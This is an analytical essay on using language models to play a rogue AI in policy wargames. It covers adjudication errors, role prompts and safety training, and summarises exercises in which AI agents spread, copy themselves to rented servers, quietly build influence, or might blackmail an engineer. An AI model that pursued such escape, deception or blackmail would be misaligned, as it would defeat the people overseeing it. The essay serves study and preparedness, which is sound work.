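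Part of the difference comes from counting games in one case and answers in the other. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns with two leaders, or about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98^31, or about 47%. That is only half of Payne's figure, and researchers dispute how much of the rest comes from the models rather than the rules.

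For the AI role, the tournament is good evidence that a model can sustain a hostile part. In most games, Payne's models avoided the drift towards diplomacy that Snow Globe's designers had noticed. But GPT-5.2 came close to it in games without a deadline, which suggests that designers should test a stand-in under the same time pressure as the planned game.

The tournament is weaker evidence that a model can play the part *well*. The models played only against each other, so their win rates don't show how any of them would do against experienced officials. They also chose from a fixed list of actions, whereas a rogue AI in an open-ended game would have to think of its own.

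Some of the models were also not their makers' strongest. Claude Sonnet 4 dated from May 2025, and Gemini 3 Flash belonged to Google's faster, cheaper line. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) suggests that top-tier versions might have produced different results. If stronger models would have played more skilfully, Payne's results understate what a game designer could get from a stand-in now. Stronger models might instead have been more cautious, which would make them better advisers but not necessarily better at playing a rogue AI.

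Another problem for designers is that a model's choices vary. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, reordering the options each time, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. A stand-in may therefore behave quite differently in two sessions with the same opening, and a session in which the players contain it shows the designer only one of the ways it might have played.

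### Uneven abilities

A model that beats champion debaters may still be poor at carrying out a plan over many months. None of the evidence above tests this directly. The persuasion experiments used short conversations, and the Metaculus Cup covered about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge on timescales of years, though capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

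The models in Payne's games showed some signs of weakness. They tended to keep pushing when they could have secured what they had already won. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 could describe how its opponents were exploiting its restraint, but it didn't change its behavior. A rogue AI that spends its first three rounds quietly building influence has to judge when to stop as well as when to advance, and act on its own assessment of the situation.

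A model's judgement can be uneven even within a single subject. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes models answering questions about a live conflict involving Iran. They tended to rate a nuclear detonation as very unlikely and nuclear threats as much more likely, which was reasonable. But many underestimated how far states keep to their institutional commitments even in a crisis that threatens their survival, and some rated the fighting as likely to make Iran abandon its non-proliferation commitments. A stand-in with the same weakness might wrongly predict that a government would abandon its procedures on the first day of an AI emergency, and base its plan on the expected chaos.

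A weakness of this kind matters because a plan can fail at any step. Suppose the AI has to persuade an engineer, anticipate the ministry's response and then keep up a cover story for six months, with chances of success of 90%, 50% and 20%. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have worked, the whole plan has a 9% chance. Superhuman persuasion that raised the first figure to 100% would bring the plan's chance only to 10%, while raising the last figure to 60% would bring it to 27%.

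A stand-in with uneven abilities can also mislead players about which defences matter, even if it wins as often as it should. If it keeps winning arguments but never manages a long deception, players may conclude that training staff to resist manipulation is the main defence, and give little thought to how a better planner would try to gain access gradually.

Defenders of this view reply that a real AI in 2027 would probably be uneven too. It would come from the same line of development as today's models and might share many of their strengths and weaknesses. A stand-in that argues brilliantly but plans poorly could represent such a system more faithfully than a human player, who is likely to do the reverse. This reply is strongest for the opening rounds. It also assumes that the next generation of models will have similar weaknesses, though developers will be working to remove them.

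### A system that moves ahead

The capability gap also widens as the game goes on. After six turns of one to three months each, the character is six to eighteen months ahead of where it started.

Wilson's forecasting results suggest how much can change in that time. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of AI forecasters scored about 20 points below the professionals on a scale where zero means equal performance. By spring 2026, the gap was 1.25 points. The questions changed between seasons, so the two scores are not perfectly comparable, but the professionals' lead was statistically significant in 2025 and no longer was in 2026. A model from mid-2025 would have been a poor stand-in for the AI forecasters of about a year later. A 2026 model could be a similarly poor stand-in in the last rounds of a game that starts in 2027, especially since the AI in that scenario is speeding up its own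 development.

If designers keep the game's opening in April 2027, newer models will eventually match the AI character they wrote, at least for the first rounds. But if they move the opening forward every year so that the game is always about the next generation of AI, the stand-in will always be a generation behind. A particular model can therefore be "strong enough" only for a specified scenario date and a specified part of the game.

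In a scenario with a fixed date, the stand-in may eventually be more capable than the character it plays. Someone who runs the April 2027 opening with a model from 2029 may have to hold the model back to keep the game faithful to its date.

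## The view that the rules and the judge set the AI's strength

People who hold a third view think a game's result mostly reflects what the designers wrote into the scenario, what the rules allow, and how the adjudicator rules on each attempt. They doubt that it depends on the ability of the model in the AI role, which people assume when they worry that a model is too weak or too strong. A mediocre model can win because the scenario has already given it control of the power grid, and an adjudicator who doesn't see why a brilliant model's plan would work can make it lose. If this view is right, a game can overstate the threat from a superhuman AI as easily as understate it.

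### An attack written in advance

The designers' influence is easiest to see when nobody plays the AI. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months from spring 2025, with 11 to 14 officials, former officials and researchers in each session. For two hours, the participants played a National Security Council committee and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

In the first of two turns, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. Participants had to decide whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent further attacks. In the second turn, a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, for reasons nobody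 knew. Participants had to recommend what to do next.

Participants' recommendations depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. Because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it, participants asked for ways to trace such an attack quickly. They also looked for steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

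In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far.

But the designers had decided how far the agents would spread. The participants' pessimism is useful evidence of how officials might react to such a powerful AI, but not of whether a real AI could become that powerful. RAND doesn't claim otherwise, since it ran the exercises to learn what officials would want to know and have ready. Even the finding about tracing the attack partly follows from the design, because the designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn.

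The second turn began with the agents spread across the world regardless of what a group had recommended in the first, so no group could learn whether its first response would have slowed them down. The agents also never communicated, so participants had to guess at their goals and couldn't offer the AI a deal, see whether it kept its side, or find out later that it had lied. Participants said they needed a better understanding of what might motivate a rogue AI.

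RAND plans to repeat the scenario with changes, such as letting participants trace the attack quickly or giving the country better-protected infrastructure. Keeping the attack fixed helps in comparing these versions. The comparison would still be rough, because RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between the first four runs, and one group was mostly junior analysts while another was all current and former officials. The designers would also have to decide beforehand how much the better infrastructure reduces the damage, so the game could not show whether the defence works.

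### Scenarios that change the winner

A scenario can also largely decide who wins when a person plays the AI. A participant in two sessions of the AI Futures Project's exercise reports that the humans easily won one and the AIs easily won the other. In the session the humans won, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect it to be in reality, and it led an international agreement to pause AI development. In the session the AIs won, China was the worried and competent government.

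The participant's explanation rests on China's position in the game, not on how clever the AI was. China had little to bargain with. The United States had more computing power and more international influence, so other countries gained by accepting an American proposal and took a risk by supporting a Chinese one. Even an economic partner such as Brazil would not back China. The session also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

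Two sessions are too few to establish the cause, however. The AI's randomly drawn goals may have differed too. One person thought China could have played more aggressively. If so, the result also reflected the skill of whoever played China.

The participant also doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises. In the second session, the AIs gained much of their power by advising important people and exploiting conflicts between them. A facilitator who lets an AI win over every adviser in a government assumes much more than the persuasion experiments showed.

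In the exercise where players shut down a rogue AI internationally and then agreed that it would probably win anyway, everyone at the table in effect acted as adjudicator. A more sceptical group might have decided that an AI with only a few computers was beaten, and the humans would have won with the same moves.

### What the players are told to want

The goal designers give a player can matter as much as the balance of power. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe three test games between AI players. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, faced a military crisis over a long-standing border dispute. In the first game, each side set its own agenda, and they avoided war, though there were demonstrations of nuclear weapons. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons,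 and the two sides again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In the third, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear use followed.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation in such games may come from the objectives rather than the models' dispositions, but warn that three cases with a few runs each can't settle the matter. Their games differed from Payne's nuclear tournament in at least two ways. Players described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu, and they had no assigned goals at first. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered, so they propose a few hundred runs with one unchanging model and one scenario, varying the type of move and the source of the goals separately.

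A game's designer can make the AI character dangerous or cautious with a single sentence of instructions. If the instructions tell the model playing the AI to escape whatever the consequences, and it then behaves recklessly, its behavior isn't evidence of how a rogue AI would act. The same applies when the AI's values are set by rolling dice, as in the AI Futures Project's exercise.

Rules can produce a pattern of behaviour even without such an instruction. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), pairs of models played a strategy game in which each tried to destroy the other's base on a small grid. A rush to nuclear weapons dominated the 54 matches, and usually only one side launched. Ricci attributes the one-sided launches largely to the rules, under which both sides chose in secret and at the same time, rather than to a failure of deterrence. The sample was small, and the models did not swap sides.

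Another explanation for escalation is the model's training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and shows of resolve but has much less about how to calm a crisis, so one would expect models trained on it to escalate readily. Panda and Reddie see wargames as a way to study human judgement, so they think that games played only by language models yield data about language models but little about how people would fight a war.

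Their objection is weaker for a crisis game in which people play the governments, because those people still supply the human judgement and the designers want the AI character to behave like an AI. But the game still produces data about one present-day model under one set of instructions. That model's choices could come from habits that a superhuman successor would not share.

League and Dawson found such a habit in their own Napoleonic wargames, where the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation in the game. They took this as a sign that the model was reciting history. A stand-in could similarly act out a familiar story about rogue AI, in which it copies itself abroad and seizes the power grid, even if the players have made both moves pointless. Repeating the game with the same model would only repeat the bias. The Napoleonic games are evidence against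 the strongest version of the third view, since the model's habits outweighed the scenario.

### Two errors an adjudicator can make

An adjudicator can make the AI look weaker than it is by rejecting a sound plan because the reasoning is too hard to follow, or stronger than it is by accepting an eloquent plan that would fail in reality.

Together they can hide much of the difference between a good player and a poor one. Let *s* be the share of the AI's plans that would really work, *a* the chance that the adjudicator approves a plan that would work, and *b* the chance that it approves one that wouldn't. The AI's success rate in the game is then

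success rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Suppose 60% of a strong player's plans are sound and 30% of a weak player's are. An adjudicator who approves every sound plan and no unsound ones (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) gives them success rates of 60% and 30%. An adjudicator who approves 70% of sound plans and 40% of unsound ones (*a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.4) gives them 58% and 49%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 9 because the difference in success rates is the difference in *s* multiplied by (*a* − *b*). If the adjudicator approves sound and unsound plans equally often, the success rate is the same whoever or whatever plays the AI.

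The ranking can even reverse. If the weak player writes so persuasively that the adjudicator approves 60% of its unsound plans, its success rate rises to 63%, above the strong player's. The strong player may also suffer more from the first error, because a plan that takes unusual insight to devise may take unusual insight to recognise. If the adjudicator approves only 40% of the strong player's sound plans, that player's success rate drops to 40%.

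A more lenient adjudicator rejects fewer good plans but accepts more bad ones. The adjudicator can ask the AI's player to explain a strange move, but a language model can produce a convincing explanation for a bad plan too. Outside specialists can't help much if the plan depends on science that only a superhuman AI would understand.

Some evidence suggests that language models are prone to the second error when they adjudicate. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) reports tests of 22 models as referees in a horror role-playing game, using 5,376 samples in which the player's wording was meant to sway the ruling. Arguments that only sounded logical were the most effective. Two models built for extended reasoning resisted no better than the others, and newer releases were not reliably harder to sway.

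The tests covered breaches of a game's written rules, which are easier to identify than bad plans in a crisis. They also did not measure how often the models wrongly rejected a good move. But how easily the referees gave in depended strongly on which model had written the player's text, so a designer who uses one model to play the AI and another to adjudicate should test that pair.

### The same action on the same roll

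In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), Daniel Epstein, who works on crisis exercises at the Long Game Project in Melbourne, measured how much rulings change with the adjudicator. The study used 378 actions from nine games about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The roles included the AI company, investigators, a regulator and the next generation of AI agents. A fixed script supplied every player's moves. Each action came with the player's claimed chance of success and a list of points for and against.

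A 20-sided die decided each action, and Epstein kept the original rolls but varied how the target was set. The first version used a rulebook to convert the player's claim into a target. In others, a language model adjusted the rulebook's target or set its own, or Epstein took the median of four models' rulings. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and 2 was added to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, setting its own target, chose 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

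The panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but many of the changes cancelled out, and the number of successes rose by only 8. With the other adjudicators, the share of actions that succeeded ranged from 66% to 76%, compared with 72% under the rulebook. Changing the adjudicator therefore mostly changed which actions succeeded and had little effect on how hard the exercise was overall.

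That can matter a great deal to the AI role, because one or two moves may decide a crisis. The exercise's published findings include that the next generation of agents often takes up its predecessors' work. That finding depended on a single action in each game, and on just 15 rulings across the nine games. The table shows how many games reached that result.

| Adjudicator | First run | Second run |
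|---|---|---|
| Rulebook alone | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Opus 5, adjusting the rulebook's target | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, adjusting the rulebook's target | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Opus 5, setting its own target | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, setting its own target | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Panel of four models | 9 of 9 | Not repeated |

The rulebook always produces the same ruling, but every model that ruled twice on identical actions and rolls gave a different count the second time. By contrast, the finding that players adopt a condition on releasing future agents rested on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every adjudicator's first run, and in eight on one repeat.

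The models were more consistent when they had less freedom. A second run by the same model changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when the model adjusted the rulebook's target, and 14% to 16% when it set its own target. The panel's answers also didn't help identify doubtful rulings. No panel member ever reported being unsure, and wide disagreement within the panel did not predict which outcomes would differ from the rulebook's.

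A consistent rulebook can still be wrong. This one set the target from the player's own claim and added a bonus when the listed points in favour outnumbered those against. On average, players claimed a 59% chance of success and the rulebook gave them 74%. If a plan needs three such actions in a row to succeed, that difference alone raises its chance from about 20% to about 41%. A stand-in that was good at listing advantages could benefit from this rulebook much as it could from a gullible judge.

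Epstein had no correct answers to compare the rulings with, so the experiment shows how much they vary but not who ruled well. It used one scenario, the players did not respond to changed outcomes, and Epstein's own organisation had built the exercise. The preprint has not gone through peer review. Still, a designer about to report that the AI "won" can easily count the rulings the win depends on and have the adjudicator make them again.

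### Dividing up the judge's work

Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist whom Epstein cites, calls the adjudicator the dominant player in a wargame, because the adjudicator decides what each move achieves and so controls the reality everyone else sees. Designers can limit that power by dividing up the adjudicator's work.

War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes a game in which faculty members discuss the students' plans and a language model adds detail to the results. When the plans lead to large-scale combat, the faculty decide the outcome and the model writes the damage assessments. Having the faculty decide keeps persuasive text from swaying the model on who wins. It also limits the AI side to what the faculty believe it could do.

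A fully automated wargaming bot could use a forecaster, a model that estimates probabilities, to decide the outcome of each move. One model lists the possible outcomes, the forecaster assigns each a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the AI tries to copy itself to rented servers, for example, the forecaster might give 15% to an unnoticed escape, 35% to an escape that the company notices, and 50% to failure. Another model then describes the chosen outcome to the players.

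This makes the odds visible, so a security specialist can object to the 15% before anyone sees the result. The designer can also give the forecaster a plain summary of the move, which removes some of the influence of the AI's prose. But the forecaster has to answer conditional questions, which AI systems have handled worse than ordinary ones. And an outcome missing from the list can't happen, so if nobody lists "the company's own staff help the AI", even a very persuasive stand-in can't get their help.

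### What a reactive opponent adds

Supporters of a live stand-in can accept much of this view and still prefer the stand-in to a script. They can use the game to find weaknesses in the human side instead of estimating how likely the AI is to win. For that purpose, the stand-in has to respond to what the players do, but it doesn't have to be as capable as a superhuman AI.

NSI's Arctic wargame of November 2025 is a good example, although the model played a state. Off-the-shelf ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives over five turns, covering about a day of crisis. The game opened with a Russian drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, stopped exports of Arctic crude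 oil and released staged footage portraying the boarding as aggression.

The response split the allies between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who urged restraint so as not to lose the public argument. The model also invented a legal basis for Russia's presence, and the allies had to debate how to answer a claim that was false but plausible enough to complicate their public messaging. A scripted event could have included the same footage only if its designers had foreseen the boarding. The disagreement arose among the human players, so the discovery did not depend on a ruling that Russia had won.

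The rules still shaped this opponent. The model's instructions penalised escalation, which the report gives as one likely reason for its caution. It never made a direct nuclear threat. Some participants thought it applied pressure regardless of what NATO did, as if it had planned its moves beforehand. The instructions adjusted the weight of the defence and foreign ministries in response to events, but only in steps of 0.1, which were too small to change its behaviour much. A model that plays live can therefore still react little to its opponent.

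The Arctic game also had no scripted version for comparison, and a human expert playing Russia might have divided the allies just as well. A designer could test the value of a live stand-in by giving half the groups a scripted AI and the other half a language model, with the same opening and adjudicator. Specialists who did not know which version each group had played could then compare the weaknesses the groups discovered.

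## Whether a model plays better when told it is superhuman

A designer who wants a stronger stand-in can start by telling the model in its role prompt that it is a superintelligence able to outthink every person alive, rather than just the AI system in the exercise. If the model can't think of better plans, this can only change how it talks. It might help more if the model can think of better plans but learned in training not to propose them. Most of the evidence on these two possibilities comes from writing tasks, chess and military games, where nobody asked the model to play a superhuman AI.

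### How a model continues a superhuman character

Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. As Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, the model learns to imitate a whole group of people with different abilities and biases, and no particular person. In an idealised version of this training, the model's output is a weighted average of what the various writers would have produced:

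model(*y* | *x*) = Σ *g*(*i* | *x*) × *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*)

The sum runs over all the writers. *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that writer *i* would follow the text *x* with *y*, and *g*(*i* | *x*) is the weight that writer *i* gets when the text so far is *x*.

A role prompt is part of *x*, so it changes the weights. "You are a cardiologist" should give more weight to text that cardiologists write. But no superintelligence has written anything, so "You are a superintelligence" can only give more weight to text by people who have written about one, such as novelists, journalists and researchers worried about AI. The model will then tend to write the character as those people imagined it, perhaps as a calm, supremely confident machine that has foreseen everything. This follows from the formula, but Abreu and colleagues did not test it.

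They do show that an imitator can outperform two writers with different specialities only if it tends to give each writer more weight on the questions that writer answers better. A prompt that names a real speciality may help with this, but a prompt about superintelligence may lead the imitator to give more weight to the writer who knows less. For example, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) knows more than a thriller writer about hiding activity in a company's server logs, but the thriller writer has probably written more about superintelligence.

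The formula leaves out the later stages of training, in which developers also reward models for completing tasks. A current model may therefore have abilities beyond those shown in the text it learned from. A role prompt could lead the model to use those abilities but can't give it new ones.

### Prompts that name an expert

Researchers have mostly tested prompts that name a human expert, and early results were encouraging. *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025) cites Salewski and colleagues, who found that models answered specialist questions more accurately when they impersonated a specialist. Later results were less favourable. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) calls the findings mixed and cites Zheng and colleagues, who found that such roles did not reliably improve answers to factual questions. *Expert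 Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) concludes that expert personas make models less accurate, though better aligned.

Multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to how a model will play a crisis game, where it has to write a plan. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to this in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took requests from real conversations in which users had given a model a role, and prepared each one with and without the role. Eight models worked through both versions over three to five turns with a simulated user. Another language model marked the answers against checklists, and a program checked whether they obeyed explicit rules, such as a word limit or a ban on certain words.

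The table shows how much a role changed five models' scores, in percentage points of each scale. The three smaller Qwen models' results were similar to the large one's.

| Model | Expert depth | Correctness | Obeying explicit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −30.1 |
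| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |

Most of the models gained more in depth than in correctness. For example, one model wrote a hospital guideline on acute heart failure with more expertise when it played a cardiologist, but it also made up a reference and broke the formatting rules. On average, made-up details increased by less than 2.5 points in six of the eight models and decreased slightly in the other two.

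Expert detail of this kind could help a stand-in win without improving its plans, because an adjudicator may approve a move that sounds as if a specialist wrote it. Following instructions less reliably could also be a problem in a crisis game if the stand-in ignores a limit of one action per round or an instruction to keep a secret from another player, though ignoring a ban on commas wouldn't matter.

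The wording of a role prompt can also change the quality of a model's work when every version already describes an expert. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compares prompts that called the model "world-class" at its task with prompts that called it "skilled". The world-class version won 61% of the judged comparisons. In a game, that win rate would correspond to an advantage of about 80 Elo points, which is useful but far smaller than the gap between a strong amateur and a chess engine. The win rate was highest for essays, at 74%. Of the four tasks, reports on the cause of a technical failure were the closest to the analysis a crisis player needs, and there the win rate was 55%, too close to half to rule out chance.

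In the same experiments, simply urging the models to try hard improved their output on all four tasks. So a model's ordinary answer is not necessarily its best, and some of the benefit of a grand role may come from the implied request for more effort, which a designer can make directly.

### How a chess model outplayed its teachers

A model trained by imitation can play better than any of the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small models on game records from Lichess, an online chess site. The models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They learned to predict the next character of the record, without seeing the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three levels of strength.

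The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The ratings come from Glicko-2, a relative of the Elo system. By the Elo formula, a 500-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.95, so the model trained on players up to 1000 should easily beat the best players it learned from.

It reached this level only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it expects a human to play it. At a lower temperature τ, the usual rule raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

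new probability = *p*^(1/τ) / (sum of *p*^(1/τ) over all moves)

Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% divide evenly between six different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and at 0.25 about 98%. The best move is the most common choice even though most players miss it, because their mistakes differ. Zhang and colleagues found that the gain was concentrated in a fairly small number of positions, where avoiding a blunder probably decided the game.

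The same arithmetic suppresses a brilliant move that few players see. Suppose 5% of players find a winning sacrifice, 60% make the same natural-looking mistake, and the rest split evenly among seven other moves. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the model's chance of playing the sacrifice from 5% to less than 1%. If no player would ever consider the move, its probability is zero at every temperature. Zhang and colleagues write that their result is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

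The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player making extra random errors, which averaging can remove, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't play like an error-prone 2000-rated one. The stronger players' moves were also less varied, which left less for averaging to correct.

A low temperature might therefore reduce a stand-in's careless errors and also make its plans more conventional. The researchers did not have to tell the chess models that they were strong. They only changed how the software chose among moves to which the models already assigned some probability.

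Abreu and colleagues later separated this averaging from two other ways an imitator can surpass its sources. It can rely on different experts for different subjects, or combine facts from several experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. They trained GPT-2, an old and small language model, on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world. In the test for averaging, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, and the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

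Combining facts comes closest to producing a new idea. For example, a stand-in might combine one writer's knowledge of procurement rules with another's knowledge of backup software and find a way into a company that neither writer had thought of. But the experiments tested the recall of facts, with no opponent trying to stop the model.

AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, not by imitating people, and developers now also train language models by trial and error on tasks such as programming. The 2024 result therefore does not establish a limit on what current models can do. It does suggest that if a model is only imitating, its best portrayal of a superintelligence will mostly be a tidier version of human thinking.

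### Pacifists and sociopaths

Early military games suggested that some role descriptions had no effect. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, with 80 games for each set-up. In each game, a single model simulated a whole team's discussion and then chose from 21 possible actions over two moves.

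The models and the experts chose about half of the actions equally often. The researchers described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist in some games and as an aggressive sociopath in others, but this made no statistically significant difference to any model's choices in either move. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when told to argue, and Lamparth and colleagues describe the discussions as having a "farcical harmony".

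Orders had more effect than personalities. When the briefing included the president's priorities, all three models changed some of their first-move choices. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. League and Dawson's later games likewise turned nuclear only after they told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

The null result is too limited to show that descriptions of character never matter. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and each had to play six people at once, which may have blurred the differences between those people. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that giving each player a separate model might work better. Hogan and Brennen did this with their hawks and doves, and the descriptions strongly affected how often war broke out.

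Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also found large effects when models simulated ordinary computer users. In one test in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, they asked 100 simulated users for personal information, with or without a visible link to a privacy policy. When the role described a person's general attitude to privacy, almost all of the users gave false information either way. When it described how the person behaves in that kind of situation, all 100 gave false information without the link, but only 21 did with it.

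These experiments show that role prompts can change a model's choices. But a model told to act as a sociopath is not necessarily a better strategist than one told to act as a pacifist, and none of the experiments measured whether describing a model as superior made it play better.

### A cautious council and a patient Russia

Models may also play below their ability because training has made them cautious. The National Security Institute at George Mason University saw a possible case in December 2023. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the game, in which an American destroyer broke down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces stopped other ships from helping it. A group of people played the senior officials of the US National Security Council, and GPT-4 separately played the same council. The institute's staff played China and responded to each council independently.

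The human council threatened force, launched cyberattacks, imposed broad sanctions and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade. GPT-4 mostly sought high-level talks and tried to limit the confrontation. China backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 it attacked the Taiwanese islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion.

GPT-4 proposed plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and countering Chinese propaganda that the human players had not considered. The players said afterwards that they would probably have looked at such plans if an adviser had suggested them. But GPT-4 kept to the priorities it had set at the start, while the humans turned to longer-term goals as the crisis developed. GPT-4 also ignored some of the questions it was asked.

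The human players guessed that the model's built-in safeguards had made it cautious. Jaffer and Jones list other possible causes too, including the wording of the prompt, the training data and the generic descriptions of the officials, but they did not test any of them. There was only one game, and the Americans playing China had heard parts of the human council's discussions. GPT-4 may also have judged that caution was wise, which would be a reasonable view for a government in a nuclear-armed crisis.

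In the institute's later Arctic game, ChatGPT played Russia and put steady pressure on NATO without openly attacking it. It sent underwater drones to look for weak points in seabed cables and placed devices to entangle vessels near the disputed platform, and it presented all of this as deniable. Any safeguards the model had did not stop it from planning covert operations against other countries when it played an adversary.

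Four specialists on Russia reviewed the game, and some thought the model too measured for the Kremlin. NSI blames the prompt's penalty for escalation and the training data, which it says leads models towards reasonable, consensus-style answers. The prompt gave Putin's leadership the most weight but did not describe his temperament or appetite for risk.

The specialists' complaint about purpose matters more for an AI role. The model's moves were consistent from turn to turn, but their purpose was often unclear. It proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no obvious Russian aim. It also cited a maritime safety convention as the basis for an exclusion zone, and the Latvian attaché pointed out during the game that the convention allows no such zones. A prompt could have supplied a clearer aim and perhaps a more volatile leader, but calling Russia's leaders brilliant is unlikely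 to have corrected the model's legal error.

### Moves that safeguards remove

Developers train released models to be considerate and honest, and to refuse certain requests, such as detailed help with a cyberattack. They often add separate filters that block such answers. A rogue AI would not have the same restraint, so a model standing in for one may leave out moves that the real system would make.

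An open refusal is the easiest to handle, because the facilitator sees it and can reword the request or rule on the move without the details. It is worse if the model chooses a milder move without saying so. For example, a model playing an escaping AI might write to the company's board about its concerns when it could have blackmailed an engineer. The players would see a plausible move and have no reason to suspect that a stronger one was available.

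Suppose an unrestrained stand-in would have a 50% chance of finding a winning plan if one exists. If there is a 60% chance that such a plan depends on a move the model won't propose, its chance of finding the plan drops to 20%. By the earlier formula, a designer who began with a 50% belief that a winning plan exists should lower it only to 44% after the model fails, compared with 33% if the model were unrestrained.

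How often this happens in crisis games is unclear. Many moves need no dangerous detail, because the AI's player can write "I break into the backup servers" without any working code. Payne's models were also released products, yet they threatened nuclear strikes in most of their games, so safety training doesn't make every model timid in every role. The problem is probably greater when an adjudicator demands technical detail before approving an attack.

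A prompt that stresses the fictional setting may recover some of the missing moves, but not reliably. Lamparth and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the simulated players were only role-playing as military decision-makers, and the results stayed the same within their margins of error. A designer can check whether the model is leaving out moves it could produce by asking it, outside its role, to list what a hostile AI might attempt in the same position. If the model lists blackmail but never tries it in any game, the cause is probably not an inability to come up with the idea.

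### Good strategists and good imitators

Li and colleagues found that choosing a more capable model often didn't fix weak role-play when the task was to imitate ordinary people. They compared 12 models with the results of 15 earlier studies of how people think and behave when their security or privacy is at stake. The models averaged between 50 and 64 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measured how closely a simulated population matched the real one.

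Within the same family, the smaller model often did better. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61, while GPT-4.1 scored 50, the lowest of all. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 64, ahead of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash at 58. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason lowered its score slightly, from 60 to 59. But the differences were mostly small, and OpenAI's newest generation of models did a little better than the one before. The results therefore don't show that greater ability always makes a model worse at imitation.

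One explanation is that capable models reason too well to play ordinary people, an effect known as hyper-accuracy distortion. Real people, for example, reuse passwords because it is convenient. But when simulated people were asked about destroying personal documents, 754 of 759 gave the most careful answer possible under one way of writing the roles, and only one mentioned not owning a shredder. Telling the models to weigh effort and convenience, as people do, raised the average score by about 2.5 points.

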